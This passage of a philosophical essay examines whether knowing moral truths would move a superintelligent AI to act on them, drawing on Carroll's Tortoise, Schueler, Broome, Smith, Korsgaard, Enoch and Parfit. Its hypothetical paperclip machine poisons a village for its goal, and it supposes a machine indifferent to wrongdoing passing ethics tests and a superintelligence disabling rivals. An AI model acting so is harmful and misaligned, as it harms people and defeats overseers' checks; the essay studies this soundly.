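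The Tortoise can no longer ask for another premise, but it can agree that Z follows and still not believe Z. Simchen accepts this, but thinks it seems to threaten logic only because philosophers assume that a rule must somehow be at work inside a person's reasoning. In his view, a rule is a representation of behaviour that people use to teach, explain and predict it. The usual rule for addition, for example, doesn't settle whether someone adding 57 and 68 should begin with the tens or the units. If the Tortoise doesn't conclude Z, Simchen would explain this by its psychology.

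Engel is less willing to leave the matter to psychology. If people infer *q* only out of habit, the habit explains how they arrive at *q* but not why they are right to believe it. A knock on the head might also leave someone believing *q*. Engel thinks that inferring has to be the exercise of a rational capacity, although he finds fault with each account of it that he reviews. On one account, a belief in the validity of the rule moves the reasoner to her conclusion. He rejects this because the belief would be another premise to reason from, like Achilles's C. Engel may well be right that reasoning takes more than habit, but a rational capacity isn't another premise either.

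### What follows and what one ought to believe

Perhaps the Tortoise's mistake is that it doesn't believe what it ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes a long tradition of regarding logic as normative. Kant thought logic teaches how the understanding ought to proceed, and Frege classed logic with ethics as a normative science.

Gilbert Harman doubted that logic directly determines how we should reason. Logic concerns which propositions follow from which, while reasoning is about changing one's beliefs. Suppose a man believes that the bakery is open on Mondays and that today is Monday, but he finds the shop dark and locked. His beliefs imply that the bakery is open, but it would be silly of him to conclude that it is. He should give up one of his beliefs instead, and logic doesn't determine which.

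Harman also argued that logic has no special relevance to reasoning. Anyone who believes that a curtain is red ought to believe that it is coloured, in much the same sense that they ought to believe a logical consequence of their beliefs, although this does not follow from the logical form of the sentences.

If Harman is right, there is a gap between a theory of what follows from what and a theory of how to reason. Steinberger (2017) explains in *Consequence and normative guidance* that closing it would take what John MacFarlane called a bridge principle, a general principle connecting facts about logical consequence with norms for belief. An obvious candidate is that anyone who believes the premises of a valid argument ought to believe its conclusion, but this gives the wrong answer in the bakery example. A better candidate is that people ought not to believe the premises without believing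 the conclusion. The man can satisfy this principle if he stops believing that the bakery opens on Mondays. A weaker candidate is that people ought not to believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion.

Philosophers often test such principles on the preface paradox. A historian writes a book that makes 500 claims, each of which she has carefully checked and believes. Because long books usually contain errors, she also believes that at least one of the claims is false, and she apologises for this in the preface. Her attitude seems reasonable. Even if each claim were 99 per cent likely to be true, independently of the others, the chance that all 500 were true would be less than 1 per cent. But the 500 claims together entail that all 500 are true, so she violates all three principles by believing every premise of this argument and disbelieving its conclusion.

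Trivial consequences are a further test. If it is raining, it follows that it is raining or Napoleon was a penguin. Any other sentence could replace the one about Napoleon, so a single belief has infinitely many consequences. Nobody could believe them all, and trying to would be pointless. Only the weakest of the three principles passes this test, because a person who has never considered whether Napoleon was a penguin doesn't disbelieve the consequence.

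Hartry Field has proposed a principle for degrees of belief that does better. Roughly, a person's doubt about a conclusion should not exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises. If the traveller has a 1 per cent doubt about each of her two beliefs, she should have at most a 2 per cent doubt that the bus has gone. The historian's 500 doubts of 1 per cent add up to 500 per cent, so the principle allows her to believe that at least one of her claims is false.

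| Principle for a valid argument | Preface paradox | Trivial consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who believes the premises ought to believe the conclusion | Fails | Fails |
| People ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion | Fails | Fails |
| People ought not to believe the premises and disbelieve the conclusion | Fails | Passes |
| Doubt about the conclusion ought not to exceed the doubts about the premises added together | Passes | Passes, if it covers only conclusions a person has considered |

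Suppose Field's principle is correct and Achilles explains it to the Tortoise. The Tortoise could agree that it ought to have almost no doubt about Z, have Achilles write this down, and go on doubting Z. Engel makes the same point about norms of reasoning generally. The Tortoise could accept both that people ought to draw conclusions by modus ponens and that the rule applies here, yet still not infer Z.

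Some philosophers hold that logical norms are part of what makes something a thought, as the rules of chess are part of what makes moving a piece of wood a chess move. On this view, the Tortoise is still open to criticism if it declines to follow logic. But even if logical norms apply to every thinker, many thinkers still reason badly.

### The disposition to infer

The traveller drew her conclusion from her beliefs about the clock and the bus only because she was also disposed to put such beliefs together. If she had lacked that disposition entirely, she could not have acquired it just by accepting more truths about logic, just as adding to the program's store could not give it a way of inferring. Her case therefore doesn't show that knowledge alone can change a mind.

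This doesn't prove Humeans right either, because her disposition to infer doesn't seem to be a desire. It isn't a goal that the world is supposed to fit, and it operates even when the conclusion is unwelcome. If a mind can pass from old beliefs to a new one without a desire, a realist may suggest that rational minds pass from moral beliefs to motives in a similar way, and Carroll's dialogue doesn't rule this out.

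The suggestion needs an argument, though, because intelligence requires a disposition to draw inferences but does not obviously require a disposition to act on moral truths. An AI that never drew conclusions could not predict or plan anything, so we can safely assume a superintelligence would draw them. The paperclip machine has to infer to compare its plans, but it can do that without attaching any penalty to poisoning the village.

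## Why accepting that one ought to act is not yet acting

At a July 1995 conference in Glasgow on Carroll's dialogue, published a hundred years earlier, G. F. Schueler described someone who accepts that he ought to do something and then doesn't do it. This case is closer to the convergence argument than Carroll's is, because a superintelligence that had drawn all the right moral conclusions would still have to act on them.

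### Mrs Ganderhoot at the kerb

In the story, published in *Mind*, Schueler is on his way to the library when he meets old Mrs Ganderhoot, who has been standing on the street corner in the rain for some time. She points out various facts about her situation. He sincerely accepts them all but doesn't offer to help her across. He is about to dash through a gap in the cars when she adds that these facts strongly support the conclusion that he morally ought to help. He agrees with that too, but steps off the kerb again without her to dart between some motorcycles.

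Mrs Ganderhoot supposes that he must have a more urgent duty, perhaps to someone on the other side who needs first aid. He assures her that there is nobody. She says that morality then requires him to help her, and he accepts this while she writes it down. Next she wonders whether he would lose a lot of money by waiting for her. He wouldn't, so he also accepts that he ought to help her all things considered. Then a gap opens in the traffic and he runs across without her.

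According to Schueler, Achilles makes three mistakes at once in Carroll's dialogue when he says that Logic would take the Tortoise by the throat. Each mistake has a counterpart in action.

| What Achilles wrongly assumes about belief | The same assumption about action |
|---|---|
| Adding C, D and E makes the argument for Z stronger | Adding "I ought to help" gives a further reason to help |
| It is always reasonable to believe what follows from one's reasonable beliefs | Having a moral reason to do something settles that one ought to do it |
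| People believe whatever it is reasonable for them to believe | People do, or at least try to do, whatever they judge they ought to do |

Mrs Ganderhoot asks about first aid before she concludes that morality requires Schueler to help, and about money before she concludes that he ought to help all things considered. She therefore does not assume that one moral reason settles what he ought to do. Philosophers disagree about whether a consideration such as money can ever outweigh a moral requirement, but Schueler has no such reason not to help.

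If people always tried to do what they judged they ought to do, weakness of will would be impossible, but Schueler's conduct at the kerb looks like weakness of will. He thinks something very similar happens with belief. A man may see that the evidence of his friend's disgraceful behaviour is overwhelming and still be unable to accept what it implies.

### Whether "ought" adds a reason

Schueler spends most time arguing that the judgement "I ought to help" reports that he has reasons to help and isn't itself one of them. If the judgement were a reason, a complete list of his reasons would have to include it along with the facts about Mrs Ganderhoot. But that longer list would support a new judgement that he ought to help, which would be true because of the facts and the earlier judgement together. The new judgement would be another reason to add to the list, and so on for ever. His reason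 to help is that Mrs Ganderhoot is old and wet and can't get across.

The same problem arises in the paperclip machine's calculation. The harm to the villagers deserved a penalty of 10,000 paperclips, which made plan A worth −9,000. If the verdict against A deserved a further penalty of 1,000, A would be worth −10,000. This harsher verdict would then deserve its own penalty, and so on. Plan A would get worse without limit, although the village had suffered no further harm.

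A moral verdict can seem to supply a reason when it is only evidence that there is one. Suppose a woman learns from a friend she trusts that an investment is wrong, but not why. She now has grounds to avoid it, but the reason is presumably whatever her friend knows, for example that the company employs children.

If Schueler is right, a machine that already knew everything about the poisoned water would not discover another reason when it learned that plan A was wrong. Defenders of the convergence argument would have to say instead that learning this makes the machine respond to reasons it already had. A person who has not noticed that the facts add up to an obligation may well respond once somebody points this out. Schueler grants that Achilles's C could have helped in the same way if the Tortoise had overlooked the connection, but neither Schueler at the kerb nor the machine has overlooked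 anything.

### Something other than a fact

In *Practical Tortoise Raising*, published in the same issue of *Mind*, the expressivist Simon Blackburn asks whether fact and reason together control the will. He argues that something else is always needed, and that unless it is already present, no amount of deliberation will end in a decision. Suppose someone told Schueler that he ought to be moved by the fact that he ought to help. If that is a fact, he can accept it and Mrs Ganderhoot can write it down, but he can still run for the gap. The same is true of any further fact about what ought to move him.

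Blackburn's conclusion is close to Hume's, since he looks for the missing item among the passions. The regress gives good reason to think that whatever moves Schueler cannot be one more accepted fact, but it does not show that it must be a desire. The traveller's disposition to infer need not be a desire either.

The regress also doesn't show that there are no moral facts. It arises just as easily for logic, and most people do not conclude that there is no fact about whether Z follows from A and B. In *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* ("Can logic move the mind?"), Engel agrees with the Tortoise that no norm of reasoning or conduct can move us on its own. He calls this a Humean conclusion, but he doesn't think it obliges anyone to give up the authority of modus ponens.

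### A rule that no desire can supply

James Dreier (1997) used the Tortoise to examine what he called the means/ends rule: if you desire something, and believe that you will get it by doing a certain act, you ought to do the act (quoted in Jollimore 2005, *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*). People who adopt suitable means to their ends display instrumental rationality (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013).

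Suppose a man wants his toothache to stop and believes that a dentist would stop it, but he has no inclination to see one because he is never moved to take the means to anything he wants. We might try to help him by giving him another desire, to take the means to his ends. Seeing a dentist would be a means to satisfying this desire too. But since he is never moved to take the means to what he wants, the new desire wouldn't get him to the dentist, and neither would any number of others.

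A man who doesn't care about keeping promises is easier to help. If he comes to want to keep them, and takes the means to his ends as most people do, he will start keeping them. Dreier concludes that the means/ends rule has a special status, because a person's reason to follow some other rule might depend on her desires, but no desire could get her to follow this one. Jollimore describes a common view that instrumental rationality gives people reasons automatically, while morality needs some further consideration to back it up. Dreier's argument supports this view.

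Peter Railton, in the same 1997 collection, *Ethics and Practical Reason*, drew a parallel between belief and action. Just as a person needs something besides beliefs to get from his beliefs to a conclusion, he needs something besides goals to get from his goals to the steps that serve them.

Brunero (2005) argues against both Railton's and Dreier's accounts of how Carroll's paradox bears on instrumental rationality. He holds that being instrumentally rational means being committed to combining willing an end with taking the necessary means. This commitment can't also be part of one of the things it combines, just as a cook can't combine eggs and flour by adding the recipe to the bowl. Brunero denies that this supports instrumentalism, the view that taking means to one's ends is all there is to practical rationality.

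His account makes the means/ends rule look less unusual. Enkrasia also requires people to combine a belief about what they ought to do with an intention to do it, and Schueler could not have combined them by acquiring more beliefs. The two rules still differ in one way. If Schueler had wanted above all to do what he ought, and had taken the means to what he wanted, Mrs Ganderhoot would have got across the street, whereas no desire would get the man with toothache to the dentist.

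Another problem is that the rule, as Dreier words it, implies that a man who wants to kill his uncle and believes arsenic would do it ought to buy arsenic. Jollimore mentions a helpful distinction from John Broome, who thinks people are required to believe what follows from their beliefs, although they may have no reason to believe it. Likewise, the poisoner is inconsistent if he keeps his aim and refuses the means, but he can resolve this by giving up his aim, as the man at the locked bakery can give up one of his beliefs.

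In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay goes further and suggests that reason doesn't contain a norm of this kind. Such a norm would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also violate, and Finlay finds no version that meets both conditions. Finlay also warns that philosophers who accept only the means/ends rule seem to have no principled reason to exclude other such norms.

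A moral realist could use that warning to argue that moral rules bind agents regardless of what they want. This may be right, but philosophers' agreement that the means/ends rule binds the man with toothache would not get him to go to the dentist.

### Korsgaard's map

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard used a similar thought to argue against realism. According to Tanyi (2017), in *Circularity, Naturalism, and Desire-Based Reasons*, her main targets were rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, Richard Price and Parfit, who hold that there are irreducible facts about what people have reason to do. Korsgaard says that, on their view, acting well means finding these facts and applying them, but an agent can then ask why she should apply them.

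Korsgaard compares knowledge to a map. In a passage quoted in *Constructivism and particularism*, she says that acting well means deciding where to go and following the map there, and that the ability to use a map "cannot be given by another map". Marking the good places or the good routes with little flags wouldn't help, because a traveller who can't use a map can't use the flags either.

A realist might answer that everyone already has the end of doing good, and that applying moral knowledge is a means to that end. Korsgaard replies that this assumes people have reason to take the means to their ends. If that principle is only another truth the agent knows, she can ask why she should apply it too, and the realist then has to rely on the same principle to answer her.

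Tanyi distinguishes two versions of the objection. In the first, the agent knows the truth but isn't moved by it. In the second, she may be moved but sees no reason to act on her motive. Korsgaard's earlier writings mostly describe the first version. By 2009 she thought the dispute over whether moral perception can motivate might be a standoff, and pressed the second.

Realists have good answers to the second version. Parfit thinks the question of application doesn't arise for some principles, and Ralph Wedgwood says it is hard to see any sense in asking whether I should do what I should do. David Copp accepts that the questions never stop but doesn't think it matters. On his view, a principle can be justified by its place in an infinite chain of justifications, even if nobody works through the chain, just as a theorem can belong to an infinite body of theorems that nobody has finished proving.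 Tanyi objects that the person asking the question is deciding what to do and needs an answer she can grasp. This objection is fair against Copp but doesn't apply to Wedgwood.

Tanyi argues that the objection also applies to people who reduce reasons to facts about desires. Suppose a woman who likes dancing learns that there will be dancing at a party, and therefore that going would satisfy one of her desires. She can ask why she should care about that fact. Donald Hubin, who defends desire-based reasons, compares an agent's basic desires to the ultimate rule of a legal system. That rule settles what is legally valid, but nobody can sensibly call the rule itself valid or invalid. Tanyi answers that we can still ask whether to follow it.

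The version about motivation is the one that bears on the convergence argument, and here realists can agree with Korsgaard. Nobody thinks realism about numbers is false because arithmetic doesn't make Hume's merchant add up his accounts. A moral realist can likewise say that there are facts about what to do, and that people act on them because of some disposition the facts don't supply. Railton described what such a disposition might be like in a 2004 paper. He thinks people do a great deal rationally but automatically, trusting their senses, memory and thoughts without first judging that they should. Tanyi replies, borrowing from Scanlon, that standing judgements about what counts as a good reason lie behind even automatic acts, so people can still question those judgements. But that doesn't mean they have to answer such questions before they act.

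Korsgaard's own view also needs something like this. She thinks people construct practical principles rather than discover them. *Constructivism and particularism*, which is sympathetic to her on this point, argues that a constructed principle is no better than a discovered one at determining its own application. Korsgaard allows that an unforeseen case may oblige a person to revise a principle, so the person can't rely on that principle to recognise such a case. Kant had already noticed the regress that results if every rule needs another rule for applying it, and he concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but can't be taught.

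So Korsgaard has not refuted realism, since everyone has to explain how people apply principles, and a realist need not expect moral facts to explain this. But defenders of the convergence argument do expect them to, because they infer that a superintelligence that knows what is right will do it.

### Whether the regress proves too much

Schueler argues that there is no special puzzle about how accepting that one ought to help can get a person to help. He points out that "ought" applies to beliefs, hopes and fears in exactly the same sense as it does to actions. If a car's engine is making a terrible noise, its driver ought to doubt that she will reach town, and nobody finds it mysterious that she does doubt it. He concludes that either the explanation that works for belief also works for action, or belief is just as puzzling.

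This suggests an objection to everything the regress seemed to show about the convergence argument. The Tortoise has a gap between its premises and its conclusion, and Schueler has one between his conclusion and his act. But people draw conclusions all the time, and a superintelligence would draw a great many. If the first gap doesn't prevent a mind from reasoning, why should the second prevent it from acting well?

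The regress alone doesn't rule out either possibility, since it doesn't show which minds have which dispositions. The convergence argument succeeds only if whatever makes a mind superintelligent also gives it the disposition to act on moral truths. We can test this by asking what a mind needs in order to know mathematics or to pursue any goal.

To know much mathematics, a mind must be disposed to infer and to give up a conjecture when it finds a counterexample. To know about the physical world, it must also respond to evidence. Here the test gives a different result from Dreier's. Jollimore thinks it must be possible, at least in principle, to doubt without irrationality that the sciences provide compelling evidence, and he suggests that people might regard moral reasons in the same way. Ignoring either would be unreasonable, but calling it irrational is a stretch. Even if Jollimore is right,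 a superintelligence would have to respond to evidence, because a mind that ignored it would be bad at predicting anything and so could not be superintelligent, whether or not it was irrational.

A mind that pursues goals must also take the means to them. An agent that behaved like the man with toothache in every part of its life would achieve nothing, and it is doubtful whether it would have goals at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a suggestion that some tendency towards instrumental rationality is part of what it is to have an intention or a desire, or to act.

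The disposition to avoid an act because it is wrong does not seem to belong on this list, because no step in a proof depends on it. An embezzler must be good at arithmetic and strictly honest with himself about what the accounts contain, or the auditors will catch him. He also follows through on his plans, as he must, but he doesn't have to be honest with anyone else.

Enkrasia is the hardest case, because a planner that never acted on its conclusions about what to do would be useless. A chess program has to play the move it rates highest, but it rates moves by how likely they are to win. If "I ought to do A" means only that A best serves my goals, any competent planner will tend to do what it concludes it ought to do, and the paperclip machine will conclude that it ought to poison the water. If "ought" has the sense that Parfit and Mrs Ganderhoot give it, a planner can ignore such conclusions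 without doing any worse by its own standards.

This also explains why the gap between premises and conclusion is so easy to overlook. Developers would repair or discard a machine that couldn't infer, because it would fail every test of mathematics or planning they set. A machine that was indifferent to wrongdoing could pass all of those tests. It could even pass a written ethics exam, as Schueler would have done at the kerb, since he gave Mrs Ganderhoot the right answer every time.

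## Whether rationality supplies the motive

Most people would call Schueler irrational as well as unkind for leaving Mrs Ganderhoot on the kerb. Defenders of the convergence argument can build on this reaction by saying that a superintelligence would surely be rational, and that a fully rational agent is moved by what it judges it ought to do. But philosophers mean very different things by "rational", and the defence works only if the word means the same in both claims.

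### Enkrasia

Schueler broke a requirement that Broome calls enkrasia, after a Greek word for self-control. In *Reasons and rationality*, Broome says that rationality requires you to intend to do something if you believe you ought to do it. His fuller version adds two conditions, that you believe you yourself ought to do it and that you believe it is up to you whether you do. So a voter who thinks the government ought to mend the roads need not intend to mend them. A woman who thinks she ought to be at her sister's wedding need not intend to go if she thinks every flight is full.

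Enkrasia requires an intention, not a result. As *The Enkratic Requirement* points out, someone may fail to do what she ought because she is clumsy, and clumsiness isn't irrational. If Schueler had turned back to help but slipped on the wet kerb, he would still have met the requirement.

Enkrasia governs how an agent's states fit together, but it doesn't determine what they are about. A man who believes he ought to burn down his neighbour's barn to avenge an insult violates enkrasia if he doesn't intend to burn it. He can comply by forming the intention or, much better, by giving up the belief. The paperclip machine complies if it has no beliefs about what it ought to do, or if it believes it ought to make as many paperclips as possible and poisons the water accordingly. It violates enkrasia only if it believes that it ought, all things considered, to choose plan B and doesn't intend to.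 Judging that plan A is morally wrong would not be enough, because it might also judge that paperclips matter more than morality.

Internalists expect an agent that reaches the right conclusion to have only some motivation to act on it, which greed can outweigh. Enkrasia requires the agent to intend to act on it, and an agent that intends to choose B has decided against A. A reliably enkratic superintelligence that concluded it ought to spare the village would therefore not pursue its older goal instead, so enkrasia would help with premise 5 as well as premise 4.

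A requirement doesn't ensure that anyone meets it, though. Broome thinks people mostly have a disposition to intend what they believe they ought to do, which often works automatically. Smith imagines a cruder mechanism, in which a man pinches himself whenever he believes he has most reason to do one thing but most wants to do another, and the pain brings his wants into line with his belief. He might pinch himself deliberately, because he wants to be rational, or by reflex, and Smith counts both as self-control. But someone could hold all the same beliefs and have neither the desire nor the reflex.

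Some philosophers hope to derive enkrasia from the means/ends rule. They argue that a person who believes, all things considered, that she ought to do something already intends to do whatever she ought to do from among her options. If so, enkrasia requires only that she take the means to an end she already has. This makes enkrasia easier to explain but harder to use in the convergence argument, because an agent would have no all-things-considered beliefs about what it ought to do until it intended to do what it ought. A machine without that intention might still know everything about right and wrong.

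### Smith's claim that rational agents converge

Enkrasia leaves an agent's final goals open, but Smith's account in *The Moral Problem* would settle them, because he held that all fully rational agents would want the same things. He took most of his conditions for full rationality from Williams. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes vividly imagining the options. Smith added that her desires must form a coherent and unified set.

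Smith needed convergence because he explained what is desirable as what we would want if we were fully rational. If fully rational people wanted different things, an outcome could be desirable for one person and not for another, and morality would not be objective. Agreement among actual humans wouldn't be enough, because it could be an accident. Even if everybody alive happened to want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, other possible beings might want something else. Smith therefore claimed that all possible fully rational beings would converge on the same desires.

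His argument went roughly as follows.

1. Reasoners who keep improving their arguments will come to agree about what is desirable.
2. It is incoherent to believe that something is desirable and not to desire it.
3. Fully rational agents are coherent.

Conclusion: fully rational agents will come to have the same desires.

The second step resembles enkrasia, but it concerns desires rather than intentions. The argument therefore depends on a disposition to bring desires into line with beliefs, which Smith included in what he meant by rationality.

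Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, asks what convergence would involve, since fully informed people will presumably go on disagreeing about chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Smith answers that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances, and rational agents need only agree about what to do in each set of circumstances. He prefers beer, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar would give him a reason to go there.

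Some preferences depend on what a person happens to like, and others do not. Sobel borrows an example from Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he doesn't want to be cruel even if he comes to like cruelty. Smith's claim therefore implies that fully rational agents would agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and which are ideals, and then agree about the ideals. This agreement would have to extend well beyond morality. Some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, while others regard it as a matter of taste, and full rationality would have to end this disagreement too.

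Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replies that much of this agreement arose between people who shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing, or depended on religious authority, bad logic or an audience in no position to object. Smith would need cases where people from radically different cultures converged for good reasons, and even those would be evidence only about humans. Smith had also cited with approval Parfit's claim that non-religious ethics is too young for anyone to predict whether everyone will agree, as in mathematics. Sobel points out that this claim is hard to reconcile with an appeal to history.

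Sharon Street describes what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, people with bizarre values and no inconsistencies. A standard example is a Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun, has thought about it carefully and makes no mistakes about the facts. Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent values, so she doesn't expect coherence to produce agreement. Her critics object that on her view Caligula would have a reason to torture people. Even if they are right about his reasons, that doesn't show he is incoherent. The paperclip machine meets the standard of coherence more easily than most people do, because it has only one final goal and doesn't have to reconcile several, as someone who cares about family, work and fairness does.

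Smith now thinks his book's argument failed, and he explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Singer and Scanlon. Both reason extremely well, and each considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and Shcanlon with those of a contractualist, who bases morality on principles people could justify to one another. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, Smith would have to know which premises deserve belief. He can't identify them by whether they lead to the truth about what is desirable, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish that truth.

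### Smith's newer argument

Smith has since made a different argument. He observes that some kinds of thing have a standard for what makes a good one. A good parasite, for example, gets plenty of nourishment from its host. Agents are beings that act on their desires and their beliefs about how to satisfy them, so he thinks there is a standard for them too. By that standard, the best agents do what they have reason to do, and would still do it if circumstances were somewhat different.

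Other agents, and an agent's own future self, can interfere with its ability to learn about means and satisfy its desires. Smith argues that agents would be most robust if each wanted everyone to have this ability and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of it. He concludes that ideal agents have these two final desires, whatever else they want. This is a narrower convergence than before, since ideal agents can still lead very different lives.

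The conclusion suits beings who are vulnerable to one another. Smith considers an agent who avoids interference by being powerful enough to dominate everyone else, and objects that this agent's success is fragile because he might easily have been weaker. A superintelligence might be so much stronger than its rivals that this hardly mattered. It could also make itself safer by disabling them than by wishing them well. Smith can answer that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents, and so would have no rivals to disable. But that answer would not give an agent outside such a world any new desires. Smith says that agents without the two desires are open to reasoned criticism unless they exercise self-control.

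### Korsgaard's claim that every agent is committed to morality

Constitutivism is the view that certain norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. The rules of chess bind only people who have some reason to play, but constitutivists think no agent can opt out of the rules of agency.

Korsgaard's version starts from reflection. Someone who feels an impulse can step back and ask whether to act on it. To answer, she needs a principle she accepts as her own. By governing herself with such principles, she makes herself into one agent instead of a collection of impulses, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. Korsgaard argues, very roughly, that a person who values anything on reflection must value her own humanity, her capacity to set herself ends, and that she can't consistently value it in herself and disregard it in others. If this is right, Caligula's cruelty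 conflicts with a commitment he makes whenever he acts.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, answers with the shmagent, a character very like an agent but without whatever aim is supposed to be part of agency. When told that he cannot count as an agent unless he aims at self-constitution, the shmagent says that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent" and asks why he should be an agent. Enoch concludes that the rules of agency, like those of chess, bind only those who have a reason to take part, and that this reason has to come from somewhere else.

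In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Anyone who plays chess, or does anything else intentionally, is exercising agency. And while a chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth playing, someone who considers whether to remain an agent is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. Even a person deciding whether to end her agency by suicide is exercising it. So if the shmagent is sincerely asking for a reason, he is already an agent.

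Enoch also considered a half-hearted participant who can't leave the game of agency but refuses to adopt its aims. Ferrero compares him to someone forced at gunpoint to play chess, who makes legal moves without trying to win. That person is only pretending to play chess, but pretending is an intentional act, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is one.

Ferrero's reply is convincing against a shmagent who argues. But he accepts that there could be beings who are wholly indifferent to the standards of agency. He says that if one of them recited the shmagent's speech, it would threaten constitutivism no more than a parrot that had learned the words. That may be so, but the paperclip machine could still poison the village without threatening constitutivism or arguing with anyone.

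Ferrero doubts that a shmagent could behave much like an agent for long. He compares Enoch's description to a joke in which a man explains the telegraph as a very long dog that barks in Boston when someone tweaks its tail in Springfield, then says that radio works the same way but without the dog. The comparison is fair if nothing explains why shmagents resemble agents. A machine's resemblance to an agent might have an explanation, since developers select systems that plan well.

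Other constitutivists think both sides have misunderstood the dispute. Matthew Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that both sides mistake the source of the authority of agency's norms, and that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection's force. Hille Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems a good answer to Enoch, but it concerns what gives norms their authority, and an agent can fail to follow an authoritative norm, as Schueler did.

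Constitutivists also have to derive moral norms from agency, which Ferrero does not attempt in his paper. He describes full agency as the capacity to act on one's appreciation of reasons, and to ask for reasons and give them. A machine might plan very well without this capacity. If we count every effective planner as an agent, the machine qualifies, but then the norms of agency may require little more than drawing inferences and taking means to ends. Critics such as Kieran Setiya doubt that the nature of agency is rich enough to support substantive norms.

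### Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit thought some final goals were irrational in themselves, however well they fitted with everything else the agent wanted. His example is a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be his and how much it will hurt. Parfit thought his preference was irrational because a pain's coming on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

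In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), John Danaher says he thinks that an agent with great skill at planning could not sustain this attitude. He calls Bostrom's reply, that by intelligence he did not mean rationality in Parfit's sense, "a dubious definitional game", but adds that it is difficult to assess in the abstract whether such an agent is possible.

Danaher's suggestion has some merit. Suppose the man has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday, and the only other appointment is an agonising one on Tuesday. On Monday he pays £10 to move the operation to Tuesday, because he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. On Tuesday morning the pain is no longer in the future, so he does care about it and pays another £10 to move the operation back, which leaves him £20 poorer with his original appointment.

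A good planner would foresee this loss and could avoid it in more than one way. The man could start caring about future Tuesdays. He could also pay for an appointment he can't change, or find a drug that would stop him minding pain on Tuesdays, and on Monday he would prefer either of these to caring. So the need to plan well makes him more consistent without making him care about Tuesday's pain.

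In a 2009 paper, Street defended a consistent version of the man with Future Tuesday Indifference, an argument Richard Yetter Chappell describes in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man's preferences change every Tuesday, she says, his earlier and later selves are practically at war. She prefers to imagine Indy, whose attitude never changes. On Tuesdays Indy feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so the prospect of it doesn't trouble him. Street thinks Indy is not obviously irrational if we imagine him in detail.

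Chappell objects that Indy hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so his preference may be sensible. To isolate the role of the date, Chappell imagines an experience machine that could make Indy suffer intensely on a Tuesday while he believed it was Wednesday, so that he would feel no detachment. Indy must choose between this and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday, he cares about suffering after all, but if he chooses the Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

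Chappell's case is a better test than Indy's of whether a goal can be irrational, and many readers will agree with him about it. But the man who chooses the Tuesday makes no error of prediction, and nobody can charge him £20 for changing his mind, because his preferences stay the same all week. He could therefore be an excellent planner even if his preference is irrational.

Telling the man that his preference is irrational would not necessarily change it. He could agree, accept that the agony is a reason to choose Wednesday, and still choose Tuesday, because agreeing does not make next Tuesday's pain matter to him. Some philosophers would not grant that he has a reason to become rational. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, could find no satisfactory argument that people have a reason to do whatever rationality requires of them. Parfit doesn't need such an argument here, since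 he thinks the agony itself is the reason. But that reason will move the man only if he is disposed to respond to it, and Parfit's criticism is that he isn't.

### Thick and thin rationality

Danaher describes Parfit's conception of rationality as normatively thick. In the thick sense, being rational includes caring about reasons, or at least being disposed to do what one judges one has most reason to do. In the thin sense, it means only what Bostrom calls intelligence, which is skill at prediction and planning.

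In the thick sense of rationality, an agent who judges that it ought to spare the village is not fully rational unless it is moved to spare it. Defenders of the convergence argument must therefore show that a superintelligence would be rational in this sense, and not just good at predicting and planning. They must also show that it would reach the right conclusions about what it ought to do, since an agent that acts on terrible moral beliefs does terrible things.

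A superintelligence would be rational in the thin sense by definition, but it doesn't follow that its judgements about what it ought to do would motivate it. The paperclip machine is also rational in this sense, and it chooses plan A.

People can easily switch between the two senses of "rational" without noticing. Someone might say that a superintelligence is bound to be rational, thinking of its forecasts and plans, and then that a rational agent does what it judges it ought to do, thinking of people like Mrs Ganderhoot. Each statement is true in its own sense, but together they do not imply that a superintelligence would do what it judges it ought to do.

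Defenders could still argue that the two kinds of rationality occur together in practice. In most people they do, to some extent, and Broome may be right that people mostly intend what they think they ought to do. The test for telling conviction from concern in a trained network would also help show whether the two occur together in a machine. Better forecasts alone would not be evidence that they do, since the paperclip machine would make them too.

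## Whether knowing what one ought to do settles what to do

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that someone could know every descriptive fact about an act, such as how much pleasure it would cause, and still sensibly ask whether it was good. He concluded that goodness is not the same as any descriptive property.

Clarke-Doane argues in his 2020 book *Morality and Mathematics* that someone who knows all the moral facts can still ask what to do. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), he directs this "new open question" argument at Timothy Williamson, who thinks that people know many moral truths and that these truths don't depend on anyone's mind. Clarke-Doane agrees that there are such truths, and even calls realism cheap, but he denies that knowing them settles what to do.

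Suppose a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can stop it only by pushing one man in front of it.

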